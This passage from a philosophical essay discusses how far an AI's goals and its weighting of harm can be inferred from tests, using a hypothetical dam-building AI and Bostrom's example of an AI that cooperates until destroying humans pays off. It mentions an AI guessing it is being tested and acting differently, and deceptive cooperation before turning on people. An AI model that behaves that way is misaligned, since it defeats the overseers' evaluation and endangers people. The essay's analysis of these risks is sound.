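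If either requirement is true, we would also know something about an AI before we saw it act. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent AI will pursue: from what its designers intended, if they were competent; from what a particular human wanted, if the AI was copied from that person's brain; and from what would be useful for almost any goal. The requirement would add a fourth. Combined with what the AI did, it might help us reject some bizarre interpretations, such as that an AI that looks after its passengers wants only to move its wheels.

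It would help much less in determining how strongly the AI cared. Suppose the company offers the dam-builder test choices. If it causes 10 units of harm to gain one unit of electricity, its *w* must be below 0.1. If it gives up 40 units of electricity to prevent the same harm, either its *w* is above 4 or it has guessed that this is a test. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom warns that an AI whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with us until it expected to calculate more of them by destroying us. Knowing that *w* must be greater than zero would not rule this out. The company would still need to find out how the dam-builder behaves when it believes nobody can stop it, which would be the most dangerous test to run.
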